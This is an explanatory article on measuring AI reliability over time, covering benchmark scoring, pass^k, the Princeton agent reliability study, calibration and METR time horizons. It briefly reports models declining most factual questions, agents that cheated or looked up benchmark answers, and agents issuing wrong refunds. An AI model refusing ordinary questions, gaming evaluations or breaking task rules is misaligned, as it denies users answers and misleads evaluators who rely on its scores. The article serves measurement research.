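# Measuring AI models over time: stability, drift and reliability on long tasks

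## What a one-shot score measures and what it holds fixed

The measurement of AI models over time concerns whether a model that does a task well once keeps doing it well: on the tenth attempt, three hours into a long job, late in a conversation, or after its developer has changed the software that serves it. Most published figures about AI models come from a different kind of test. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a fixed way of marking the results. Testers usually run each task once, under the same conditions for every model, and report the share that came out right. That share is the one-shot score. (In machine learning "one-shot" can also describe a prompt with one worked example in it, which is unrelated.)

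### How a benchmark produces a number

Each task in a benchmark is an item. The tester sends item $i$ to the model, collects the reply and hands it to a grader, which returns $y_i = 1$ for a success and $y_i = 0$ for a failure. With $N$ items, the score is the mean:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i$$

The grader can be a few lines of code, another language model or a person. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* compares these options. Code is cheap to run and reproducible, but it rejects valid answers that come in an unexpected form. A language model can grade free text, but its verdicts vary from run to run, and it has to be calibrated against human judgement.

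According to the same guide, each task has its own success rate, perhaps 90% on one and 50% on another. If $p_i$ is the chance of success on item $i$, then $S$ estimates only the average of the $p_i$. A model that always passes the same half of the items and always fails the rest has the same expected score as a model with a 50% chance of success on every item.

Benchmarks of factual knowledge use the simplest form of this procedure. One in current use, SimpleQA Verified, has 1,000 short questions with stored answers. For example, the stored answer to "On what day was the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim born?" is June 24, 1896. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the set down from 4,326 questions that OpenAI had published a year earlier, which included a good deal of repetition, such as 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. The model answers without a search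 tool, because with one, scores are near perfect and no longer measure what the model itself has stored.

Haas and colleagues also favoured questions that leading models of the time got wrong. Scores therefore depend on how hard the question set is, and a score of 55% does not mean that a model will answer 45% of ordinary factual questions incorrectly. Scores are useful mainly for comparison with others on the same set.

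A grading model labels each reply correct, incorrect or not attempted. Google's version of the benchmark then takes the harmonic mean, $2ab/(a+b)$, of $a$, the share of all questions answered correctly, and $b$, the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, a separate run by a research group that tracks AI progress, reports $a$ itself, the $S$ above. The choice of score can change how models compare. In the 2025 results, Claude Opus 4 attempted only 35.5% of the questions and got 19.2% of the whole set right, while Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted nearly all of them and got 27.8% right. Their harmonic means were almost equal, at 28.3 and 28.2.

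### Models, agents and services

A language model in the strict sense is a trained network: a very large set of numbers, its weights, that turns a text into probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of one). Software then draws a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The sampling temperature $T$ controls how adventurous the draw is. If the network gives candidate $j$ a raw score $z_j$, the probability of drawing it is

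$$P_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

Suppose a model asked for Racim's birth year can answer only 1896 or 1897, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 at $T=1$. The probabilities become 0.69 and 0.31 at $T=0.5$, and 0.55 and 0.45 at $T=2$. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of 1896 approaches 1. At $T=1$ the model gives the correct year, 1896, six times in ten on average, but a one-shot run records either a 1 or a 0.

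The context window is the largest amount of text the network can take in at once, including instructions, the conversation so far, any documents, and the reply in progress. Text outside the window has no effect on the next token.

An agent is a language model that acts in steps through tools such as a browser or a code editor. Its scaffold is the prompts, tools, memory and control code that let it do this, and its trajectory is the full record of one run, including actions and results. Anthropic's guide notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and scaffold together. The guide also distinguishes what an agent reports from what it did. For example, a flight-booking agent may say it has booked a flight, but the grader checks for the reservation in the airline's database.

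Most people reach a model over the internet through an endpoint, which is an address together with the hardware and software behind it. Programs send requests through an API, and most individual users type into a chat app. A snapshot is a dated version whose weights the developer says will not change. For example, "gpt-5.4-2026-03-05" is a snapshot, while "gpt-5.3-chat-latest" refers to whatever version the developer currently puts behind that name.

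### What the score holds fixed

A benchmark run settles a number of things that later use leaves open.

| Condition | In the benchmark run | After deployment, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tries | One per item | A support agent meets the same refund request 200 times in a week |
| Task length | One short reply | A company has the model move a database, which takes hours and hundreds of steps |
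| Prior conversation | None | The question comes forty messages into a chat about something else |
| Wording | One phrasing for every model | Users paraphrase, misspell and switch languages |
| Opponent | Nobody disputes the answer | A user insists that a correct answer is wrong |
| Serving system | One endpoint, one set of settings | The provider edits the hidden instructions in its chat app |
| Date of the questions | The day the authors wrote them | An official leaves office and the stored answer goes out of date |
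| Grader | One program with one set of rules | The developer retires the grading model, and its successor marks more strictly |

Changing only the wording of a prompt can change a model's score substantially. Until August 2026, Epoch AI sent models the SimpleQA Verified question with no other text. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 64%, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model that declines 82% of the questions cannot score above 18%, whatever it knows, so the old scores partly measured willingness to guess. On 27 August, Epoch AI began adding a short instruction that wrong guesses carry no penalty, after testing nine wordings on 12 models. Without any retraining, refusals among the re-evaluated models fell from 15% on average to under 1%, and Epoch AI retired the earlier scores.

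The serving system has a smaller effect, but on far more people, because nearly all benchmark scores come from APIs and most individual users use chat apps. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts from nine benchmarks to seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families, through both the API and the chat app. They ran every item five times, opened a fresh chat each time and submitted the paired requests within seconds of each other. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 when both were tested through the API.

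The cause of the gap is less clear. Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the chat apps' behaviour through the API, using publicly circulated copies of the hidden instructions and a range of temperature and reasoning settings, but could not reliably close the gap. Providers do not generally reveal which version of a model answers in the app, so some of the 3.4 points may come from the app running a different model rather than treating the same one differently. The distinction hardly matters to a buyer who has only the API score.

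The score also depends on the grader. Haas and colleagues found that the original grading instructions were too strict about numbers. The reference answer for the length of the 1989 Cape Town Cycle Tour is 105 km, and the old grader marked 103 km wrong. They rewrote numeric answers as acceptable ranges (here 103 to 107 km), and on the same 1,073 questions Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 56.5 to 58.4. Some benchmarks guard against inconsistent grading. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), for example, averages three grades from Gemini 2.5 Pro for each answer in its factual-recall test. Averaging reduces chance variation in the grades but doesn't correct for a grader that is consistently too harsh.

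Benchmark writers often put dates in questions so that the correct answers don't change over time. For example, SimpleQA Verified includes a question about how many games a basketball player appeared in "during the 2017-18 season". Users tend to ask about the present instead, so their questions differ from those in the test. A gap between test inputs and the inputs a model receives in use is called distribution shift.

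### What one-shot scores do well

Fixed conditions also make the scores useful. If every model gets the same questions, phrasing and grader, a difference in scores can at least be attributed to the models as served. Running each item once is the way to find that difference with the fewest queries, and each repeat run adds as many again. To make five runs through chat apps practical, Wang and colleagues had to replace six standard benchmarks totalling 28,659 items with a distilled set of 858.

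Rankings hold up well when the questions change but their type does not. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a factual benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Artificial Analysis, the evaluation company that runs it, publishes some of the questions and keeps others private. According to the company's *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, scores on the public and private questions correlated at 0.991 across 86 models in October 2026, with a mean difference of 0.2 points. Indexes that combine many benchmarks extend the comparison over years. On Epoch AI's combined index, GPT-4 held first place for roughly a year from March 2023, and no model since has led for even a third as long.

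The ranking is less reliable when the conditions of use change. Wang and colleagues found that systems could rank in a different order in the chat app than through the API.

### Reliability, stability and drift

Reliability is how dependably a system performs as required over repeated use and ordinary variation in conditions. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, quotes an international standard that defines it as performing as required "without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". A one-shot score covers only one set of conditions and no time interval.

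A system is stable if its behaviour does not change while the inputs that should matter stay the same. A model that gives 1897 for Racim's birth year every day for a year is stable, but wrong every time. Stability is therefore useful mainly when the answers are also correct.

Drift is a change in behaviour or in a score over turns, days or versions, in either direction. If an update leads the model to answer 1896 instead, it has drifted by improving. (A company whose own software relied on the old behaviour may still have a problem.)

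A score can also drift while the model stays the same. When Artificial Analysis removed questions from AA-Omniscience that no longer separated models because they had become too easy, most models scored lower, and the company noted that the drop reflected the dataset, not the models. It is harder to notice when a model changes but its score doesn't. If an update makes a model get 60 questions wrong that it used to get right on a 1,000-item benchmark, and 60 right that it used to get wrong, $S$ stays the same even though the model's behaviour has changed on 12% of the items. Only an item-by-item comparison would reveal the change.

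### Reliability in aviation and nuclear power

Engineers in safety-critical industries have long treated reliability separately from average performance. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for example, sets stricter limits on aircraft system failures that have worse consequences. Its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) limits the probability of a failure that significantly reduces safety margins to about one in 100,000 per flight hour. The limit is about one in ten million for a failure that could kill a small number of people, and about one in a billion for a catastrophic failure, which usually means the loss of the aircraft. No single fault may be enough to cause a catastrophic failure. An average over all flights would hide these rare failures.

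Nuclear regulators measure the reliability of emergency diesel generators by the share of demands on which they start. The generators supply a reactor with electricity when its grid connection fails, and sit idle the rest of the time. *Item B-56* of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) records that generators at operating plants started on about 94% of demands, against a goal of 99% for new plants. An interim NRC programme called for testing each generator at least monthly, and more often if it had failed two or more times in its last 20 demands. If starts are independent, a generator that meets the 99% goal will fail that often in about 2% of runs of 20 demands, and one at 94% will do so in about a third of them. The rule is crude, but it can detect a change in a single generator over time, which a fleet average cannot do.

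Researchers applied the idea to AI once models began to take actions as well as answer questions, because a wrong refund or a deleted file harms someone regardless of the model's average score. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) drew on these industries for their measures of agents in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that average benchmark accuracy measures only capability. They say a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions, and evidence, which is no longer valid once the model, its document collection or its tools change.

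Aviation's limit of one failure in a billion is harder to apply to language models. A model that answered all 1,000 items of a benchmark correctly would have shown, at 95% confidence, only that its failure rate on items of that kind is below about 0.3%. By the same arithmetic, showing a failure rate below one in a billion would take some three billion trials without a failure. Aircraft makers instead analyse the design to work out which combinations of component faults could bring the aircraft down and how likely each one is. Nobody can yet break a language model down into components with known failure rates, so evaluators have to rely much more on repeated trials.

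## Running the same task many times

Suppose two systems both score 80% on a benchmark. System A always solves the same 80% of the tasks and always fails the rest, while system B has an 80% chance of success on every task. Running each task eight times distinguishes them, because A succeeds every time on 80% of the tasks and B on only about 17% ($0.8^8 \approx 0.17$).

### pass@k and pass^k

Two measures summarise repeated runs. pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all $k$ succeed. If each run succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

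$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

For system A, pass@8 and pass^8 are both 80%. For system B, pass@8 is nearly 100% but pass^8 is 17%. Pass@k is the useful measure for a programmer who can run eight drafts against a set of tests and keep one that works. An airline whose agent handles the same request from eight customers needs a high pass^k, because each customer gets only one run.

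Nobody knows $p$, so testers run a task $n$ times, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, and count the successes, $c$. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to pick $k$ of the $n$ runs. Of these picks, $\binom{c}{k}$ contain only successes and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ contain only failures, which gives the estimates

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

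With four successes in five runs, the counting formula gives a pass^2 of 6/10, or 0.6. Squaring the observed success rate would give 0.64. Unlike the counting formula, squaring overestimates pass^2 on average, because chance errors in $c/n$ raise the expected value of its square.

The benchmark's pass^k is the mean of these estimates over all tasks. It can't be calculated from the one-shot score $S$ alone, since A and B both have a one-shot score of 0.8 but differ in pass^8. Raising 0.8 to the eighth power gives 17% for both. The one-shot score only sets limits on pass^k, which is lowest, at $S^k$, when every task has the same chance of success, and highest, at $S$, when each task either always succeeds or always fails.

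Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k along with τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations for a shop and an airline. One language model plays the customer. The agent has a written policy to follow and tools for looking up and changing records. The grader compares the final database with the correct one. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, solved under half of the tasks. On the retail tasks, its pass^8, the chance of solving the same task in all eight attempts, was below 25%.

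Newer agents do better but still have a gap between the two measures. *E-Bench* (2026) tests multi-step tool use in real software products and gives no partial credit. Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had the highest average success rate of the 11 models, at 73.8% over three runs. Its pass@3 was 87.6% and its pass^3 was 58.8%, which means it solved 59% of the tasks in all three runs, 29% in one or two, and 12% in none. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, its pass^3 would have been about 40%, so Kimi-K3 falls between systems A and B. GPT-5.5 solved 25% of the tasks in some runs but not others.

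### Why results vary at temperature zero

Random sampling of tokens explains some of this variation, but results also differ at temperature zero, where the software always takes the token with the highest raw score. Computers store a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the last digit. In standard double precision, $(0.1+0.2)+0.3$ gives 0.6000000000000001, while $0.1+(0.2+0.3)$ gives 0.6.

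Servers process requests from many users together in batches, and the batch size depends on how busy the servers are. Rabanser and colleagues list changes in batch size among the causes of varying results, along with floating-point rounding and the order in which a chip schedules its calculations. The effect on the raw scores for possible next tokens is usually too small to matter. But if 1896 and 1897 have almost the same score, a tiny change can swap their order, and the model then generates every later token from a different text. If an agent's search query differs by one word, the search can return different web pages.

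The environment varies too. Yao and colleagues ran their agents at temperature 0 but their simulated customers at temperature 1, so the agent faced a somewhat different conversation each time. This is a fair test of reliability, since real customers also vary, but a less clean test of stability, because some failures may come from what the simulated customer said.

### The Princeton study

τ-bench repeats tasks but, as *ReliabilityBench* (2026) points out, it doesn't reword them or make tools fail. The Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues does both. It covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA consists of questions that require web browsing, files or code and have short, checkable answers, and the researchers used a subset of 165. From τ-bench they used only 26 airline tasks, because the other 24 had errors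 in their grading or instructions.

Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers then wrote five paraphrases of each task with GPT-4o, made tool calls fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of data and tool descriptions. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100, that it had succeeded. They set the temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models don't offer that setting and ran on their default settings, so reasoning models and the others were not compared under exactly the same conditions.

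The study's twelve metrics fall into four dimensions:

| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Do repeated runs go the same way? | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, resources |
| Robustness | Does accuracy hold up when conditions change? | Tool faults, changed formats, paraphrased instructions |
| Predictability | Does stated confidence match results? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
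| Safety | How often does the agent break rules, and how badly? | Compliance, harm severity |

The overall reliability score gives equal weight to consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety is reported separately because an average could hide rare but severe failures. Compliance is the share of tasks without a rule violation. Harm severity is calculated only from tasks with a violation, and equals 1 minus the average weight of the worst violation in each task, with possible weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. GPT-4o judges both. Recent models break the rules less often, and the most common violation is a wrong charge or refund.

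The study's main finding is that reliability has improved much less than accuracy, moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. According to Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, accuracy on GAIA rose from 46.7% to 79.2% between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, while the reliability score rose from 0.74 to 0.84. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but accuracy closed about 60% of the gap to a perfect score and reliability a little under 40%.

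### Outcome consistency and its correction

Outcome consistency describes how often repeated runs of a task end the same way. If $\hat p_t$ is the share of successful runs on task $t$, and there are $T$ tasks, the current formula is

$$C_{\text{out}} = 1-\frac{4}{T}\sum_{t}\hat p_t\,(1-\hat p_t)$$

A task that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. A 50/50 split would score 0, but it can't occur in five runs.

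The February 2026 preprint used a different formula, which divided the variance of the five results by $\hat p_t(1-\hat p_t)$ and subtracted the ratio from 1. For results that are either 0 or 1, the usual sample variance over $K$ runs is exactly

$$\hat\sigma_t^2 = \frac{K}{K-1}\,\hat p_t(1-\hat p_t)$$

The ratio with five runs was therefore 1.25 for every task with mixed results. This gave a score of −0.25, which the software raised to 0. A task with four successes got the same score as one with three, and the metric was just the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed.

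Four readers independently spotted the mistake. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the study's latest results, the team attributes it to dividing by $K-1$ instead of $K$. That is only part of the problem, because dividing by $K$ in the old formula would have made the ratio exactly 1, and every mixed task would still have scored 0. The new formula works because it divides by 1/4, the largest variance a pass/fail task can have.

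The correction makes agents look more consistent. In *New Paper*, their summary of the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave consistency scores of 30% to 75%. The tracker's scores now run from 0.55 to 0.87, although it also includes newer models and fixes that stop agents from looking up GAIA's answers. With five runs per task, the chance that two runs of a task end differently is $\tfrac{5}{8}(1-C_{\text{out}})$. That is about 28% at the tracker's lowest score and 8% at its highest, which is still a lot for an agent that issues refunds without supervision.

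An agent that always fails also scores 1 on outcome consistency, which is a weakness when people read the number on its own. The lowest-ranked agent on the tracker solves 16.7% of tasks and has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while an agent that solves 71.1% has 0.71. Rabanser and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that steady failure is easier to manage, because a company can find out which tasks the agent can't do and give them to people. That is a good reason to report consistency alongside accuracy, but not to prefer the more consistent agent. pass^k avoids the problem because a failed run never raises it, but it combines ability and consistency in one number.

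### Differences in how agents do a task

Two runs can reach the same result in different ways. An agent may complete every order even if it sometimes charges the customer's card before checking stock and sometimes checks first. But if something interrupts the agent halfway, only a run that charges first can leave the customer charged for an item that is out of stock.

The study compares runs in two ways. To compare the mix of actions, it works out what share of each run went to each type of action, and measures the gap between these distributions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

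$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\text{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

Here $\text{KL}(P\,\|\,M)=\sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{M(a)}$, where $a$ ranges over action types. It compares the order of actions using the Levenshtein distance (the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other) divided by the length of the longer sequence. Each score is 1 minus the average over all pairs of runs.

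Suppose one run looks up the customer, looks up the booking and issues a refund, and another swaps the first two steps. Both runs take the same actions, so the mix scores 1. Turning one three-step sequence into the other takes two edits, so the order scores 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33.

Agents scored much higher on the mix of actions than on their order. Rabanser and colleagues call this pattern "what but not when" and take it as a sign of unstable planning. But part of the gap is guaranteed by the formulas, because actions that line up in two sequences are also shared by the two runs, so the order score can never exceed the mix score. The size of the gap can still be informative. On GAIA, Gemini 3.5 Flash scores 0.82 for the mix and 0.61 for the order.

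It also matters when two runs diverge. Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, gave more weight to differences late in a run because early variation is often just the agent exploring. In one software-engineering test with GPT-5-mini, this weighting raised the order score from 0.58 to 0.74, so most of the variation came early. In a data-processing test with Kimi-K2, it lowered the score from 0.43 to 0.36, which suggests that the runs diverged while the agent was assembling its final results.

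Resource use, such as cost and time, also varies between runs. To score this variation, the study divides the standard deviation of each quantity by its mean, averages these ratios and takes $e^{-\text{average}}$. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores of 0.85 on τ-bench and 0.73 on GAIA correspond to typical spreads of about 16% and 31% of the mean.

### Rewording, faults and changed formats

For robustness, the study divides accuracy under changed conditions by accuracy under normal ones and caps the result at 1:

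$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{changed}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\,1\right)$$

An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. Most models score close to 1 when tools fail or formats change, and the largest differences between models come from paraphrased instructions. The paraphrases imitate hurried typing, such as "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?" On GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 69% of its accuracy, compared with 88% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

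Rewording a task generally hurts performance less on τ-bench than on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline agent in τ-bench has only a few possible actions, so a slight misreading often leads to the same tool call. On GAIA, a slight misreading can start a different web search and take the agent further and further off course.

Paraphrases don't always keep a task equally hard, though. One of the study's own examples replaces a question about the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower with a question about Paris, which saves the agent a step. Raj and colleagues address a related problem, that a drop after rewording may be ordinary run-to-run variation. They run both the original and the altered task several times and compute

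$$\text{MMD}^2 = E[k(\tau,\tau')]+E[k(\tilde\tau,\tilde\tau')]-2E[k(\tau,\tilde\tau)]$$

where $k$ measures the similarity of two trajectories, $\tau$ and $\tau'$ are runs of the original task, and $\tilde\tau$ and $\tilde\tau'$ are runs of the altered one. The result is large only if runs of the same version resemble each other more than they resemble runs of the other version. Their separate test of whether final results are perfectly consistent is less useful, since a single disagreement is enough to show that they aren't.

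The near-perfect scores for tool failures probably overstate how well agents handle them. In the pseudocode that the Princeton researchers published, the testing software retries a failed call up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time. Since the software injects a fault into 20% of calls, the agent would see an error in only about 2% of all calls.

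Changing a task's format can also hurt performance far more than the study found. Raj and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini and Kimi-K2, each in a different scaffold, on software engineering, data processing and function calling. When the instructions were reworded, pairs of runs both succeeded or both failed 75% to 90% of the time. When the researchers switched the function-calling tasks from JSON to XML, two common formats for structured data, Kimi-K2's accuracy fell to 0.1%. It wrote XML with missing brackets and mismatched tags, although the same calls worked in JSON.

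In another test, the researchers moved the description of a software bug into a simulated issue tracker, so the agent had to fetch it with a tool. Kimi-K2 solved only 25% of the tasks. Its mix of actions was still very consistent (0.93), but their order was much less so (0.55). Robustness scores therefore depend heavily on which changes the testers choose, and a high score is weak evidence of robustness to other changes.

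### Whether agents know when they have failed

If an agent could tell which of its results were wrong, a company could send those to a person and accept the rest. The Princeton study measures this in three ways. For calibration, it sorts tasks into bins by stated confidence and compares the average confidence $\bar c_b$ in each bin with the share of successes $\bar y_b$:

$$P_{\text{cal}} = 1-\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar y_b-\bar c_b\right|$$

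Here $n_b$ is the number of tasks in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total number of tasks. An agent scores 1 if its success rate matches its stated confidence at every level, for example if it succeeds on 70% of the tasks for which it states 70% confidence.

Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Statisticians call it AUROC, and guessing gives 0.5. An agent that states 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is no help in finding the failures. The Brier score combines the two properties. With $c_i$ the stated confidence and $y_i$ the result, 1 or 0, the study uses

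$$P_{\text{Brier}} = 1-\frac{1}{T}\sum_i (c_i-y_i)^2$$

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's, but discrimination on GAIA did not improve and in some cases got worse. For example, it fell from 0.77 with Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.57 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. On τ-bench, using stated confidence to choose which results to trust worked no better than choosing at random for most models. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. These estimates are rough because they are based on 26 tasks and the best agents had few failures.

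Some of the improvement in calibration may simply be improvement in accuracy. An agent that states 100% confidence every time and succeeds on 80% of tasks gets 0.8 for both calibration and the Brier score. If its accuracy rises to 90%, both scores rise to 0.9, although it has learned nothing about its own mistakes. The scores of Google's models on τ-bench look much like this:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration | Brier score | Discrimination |
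|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.8% | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8% | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1% | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.57 |

Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of raw accuracy, but two of them, including the Brier score, depend on accuracy when agents are overconfident. This also affects the overall ranking, because the tracker's predictability score equals the Brier score for all 15 agents. Discrimination gives a buyer more information beyond accuracy than these two metrics do.

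A reviewer on PREreview, a site for open reviews of preprints, also objected that language models' reports of their own confidence are often poorly calibrated and depend on how the question is phrased, and that the overall score counts the same property more than once if several metrics are correlated. The researchers reply that ordinary users of commercial models can't inspect the models' internal states, so asking a model is their only practical way to measure its confidence. The answers are therefore a fair test of what a customer can find out today, though they may understate what the internal states would reveal.

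### Model size and the newest agents

Larger models generally did better on calibration, robustness and safety, but smaller ones were often at least as consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more between runs. Smaller models may also be more consistent because they fail more tasks every time. The researchers give this explanation for why some models are more consistent on GAIA's hardest questions.

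Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro are fairer to compare because their accuracy is almost the same. On τ-bench, Flash, the smaller and cheaper model, has higher outcome consistency, 0.86 against 0.79. On GAIA, where the study used over six times as many tasks, Flash's advantage nearly disappears, at 0.84 against 0.83.

The newest agents on the tracker use models released between February and May 2026. According to Princeton, they are all clearly more accurate than earlier ones, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA. The agent with the highest overall reliability, 0.87, solves 74.6% of tasks, while three less reliable agents solve 79% to 80%.

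Rankings also depend on the benchmark. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a reliability of 0.89 on τ-bench, ahead of Gemini 3.5 Flash at 0.86. On GAIA, Gemini 3.5 Flash is ahead, at 0.84 to GPT-5.5's 0.79. The study tested only one scaffold per benchmark, and a different scaffold could change these results.

### Is reliability just capability?

Reliability needs measuring separately from accuracy because two agents with the same accuracy can fail in different ways, as systems A and B do. Rabanser and colleagues accept in an appendix that a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable, but only at the limit of perfect accuracy. An agent that gets everything right is consistent, and it can state full confidence every time without being wrong. Current agents are well short of perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve.

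The sceptic has a point about some of the metrics. Calibration and the Brier score rise with accuracy when agents are overconfident, and outcome consistency approaches 1 as failures become rare. But a model's average score alone doesn't show how much its results on each task vary between runs. *E-Bench* found that even the best model it tested had mixed results on more than a quarter of the tasks, solving them on some runs and failing them on others.

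The researchers also consider the objection that reliability isn't always desirable. For example, a brainstorming tool that gives the same ideas every time is consistent but not very useful. They reply that users can drop or reweight the metrics to suit the job. This is reasonable for one company choosing an agent, but it means a single ranking by overall reliability can't suit everyone.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan also say that an agent doing high-stakes work without supervision would have to be between 99.9% and 99.999% accurate for reliability to stop mattering. At 99.9%, an agent that handles 10,000 refunds a day would still get about ten wrong. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach this range. They admit that extending the recent trend in a straight line would bring agents to perfect reliability in about three years, but they expect each tenfold cut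 in unreliability to be as hard as the one before.

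## How success falls as tasks get longer

An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time would finish about one in 22,000 jobs that each require 10,000 correct steps in a row.

### The simplest model

Suppose a job has $n$ steps. Each step succeeds with probability $p$, the steps are independent, and one mistake ruins the job. The agent then finishes with probability $p^n$. The horizon $H_s$ is the number of steps at which the success rate falls to a chosen level $s$. Setting $p^n = s$ and taking logarithms gives

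$$n\ln p = \ln s, \qquad H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Success per step | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps | 100 steps |

Raising single-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds only nine correct answers per thousand, but it makes the horizon ten times longer. When the accuracy $p$ is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly $0.69/(1-p)$ steps, so halving the error rate doubles it. A much larger gain at lower accuracy, from 50% to 60%, lengthens the 50% horizon only from 1 step to 1.4.

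*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that progress can seem to level off on short benchmarks while the length of job a model can finish keeps growing exponentially. Short benchmarks also measure these late gains poorly. On 1,000 items, a 69-step agent would make about ten errors and a 693-step agent about one, and a few mistakes in the answer key would obscure that difference.

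Real agents violate the model's assumptions. They sometimes notice and repair mistakes, which lengthens the horizon. But Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy per step fell as a run went on, partly because models make more mistakes when their context contains earlier ones.

### METR's time horizon

Few real jobs divide into equal steps, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

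METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. It then puts the model in a scaffold, runs it six times on each task, and has reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated. Finally, it fits a logistic curve to the results, with human time on a logarithmic scale:

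$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $S(t)$ is the predicted success rate on tasks that take a person time $t$, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls. Setting $S$ to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of $h\cdot 4^{-1/\beta}$. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, so $\beta$ was about 1.

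The hours measure a task's difficulty, not how long a model can work alone. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. METR times people who come to each task without background knowledge, so a two-hour task is one that would take a freelancer or new employee two hours.

A model with a two-hour horizon may always succeed on some two-hour tasks and always fail on others, rather than having a 50% chance on each. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. That puts it between system A, which always passes or always fails a given task, and system B, which has the same chance of passing every task.

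The human times are a weak point. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that taking failed human attempts into account raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

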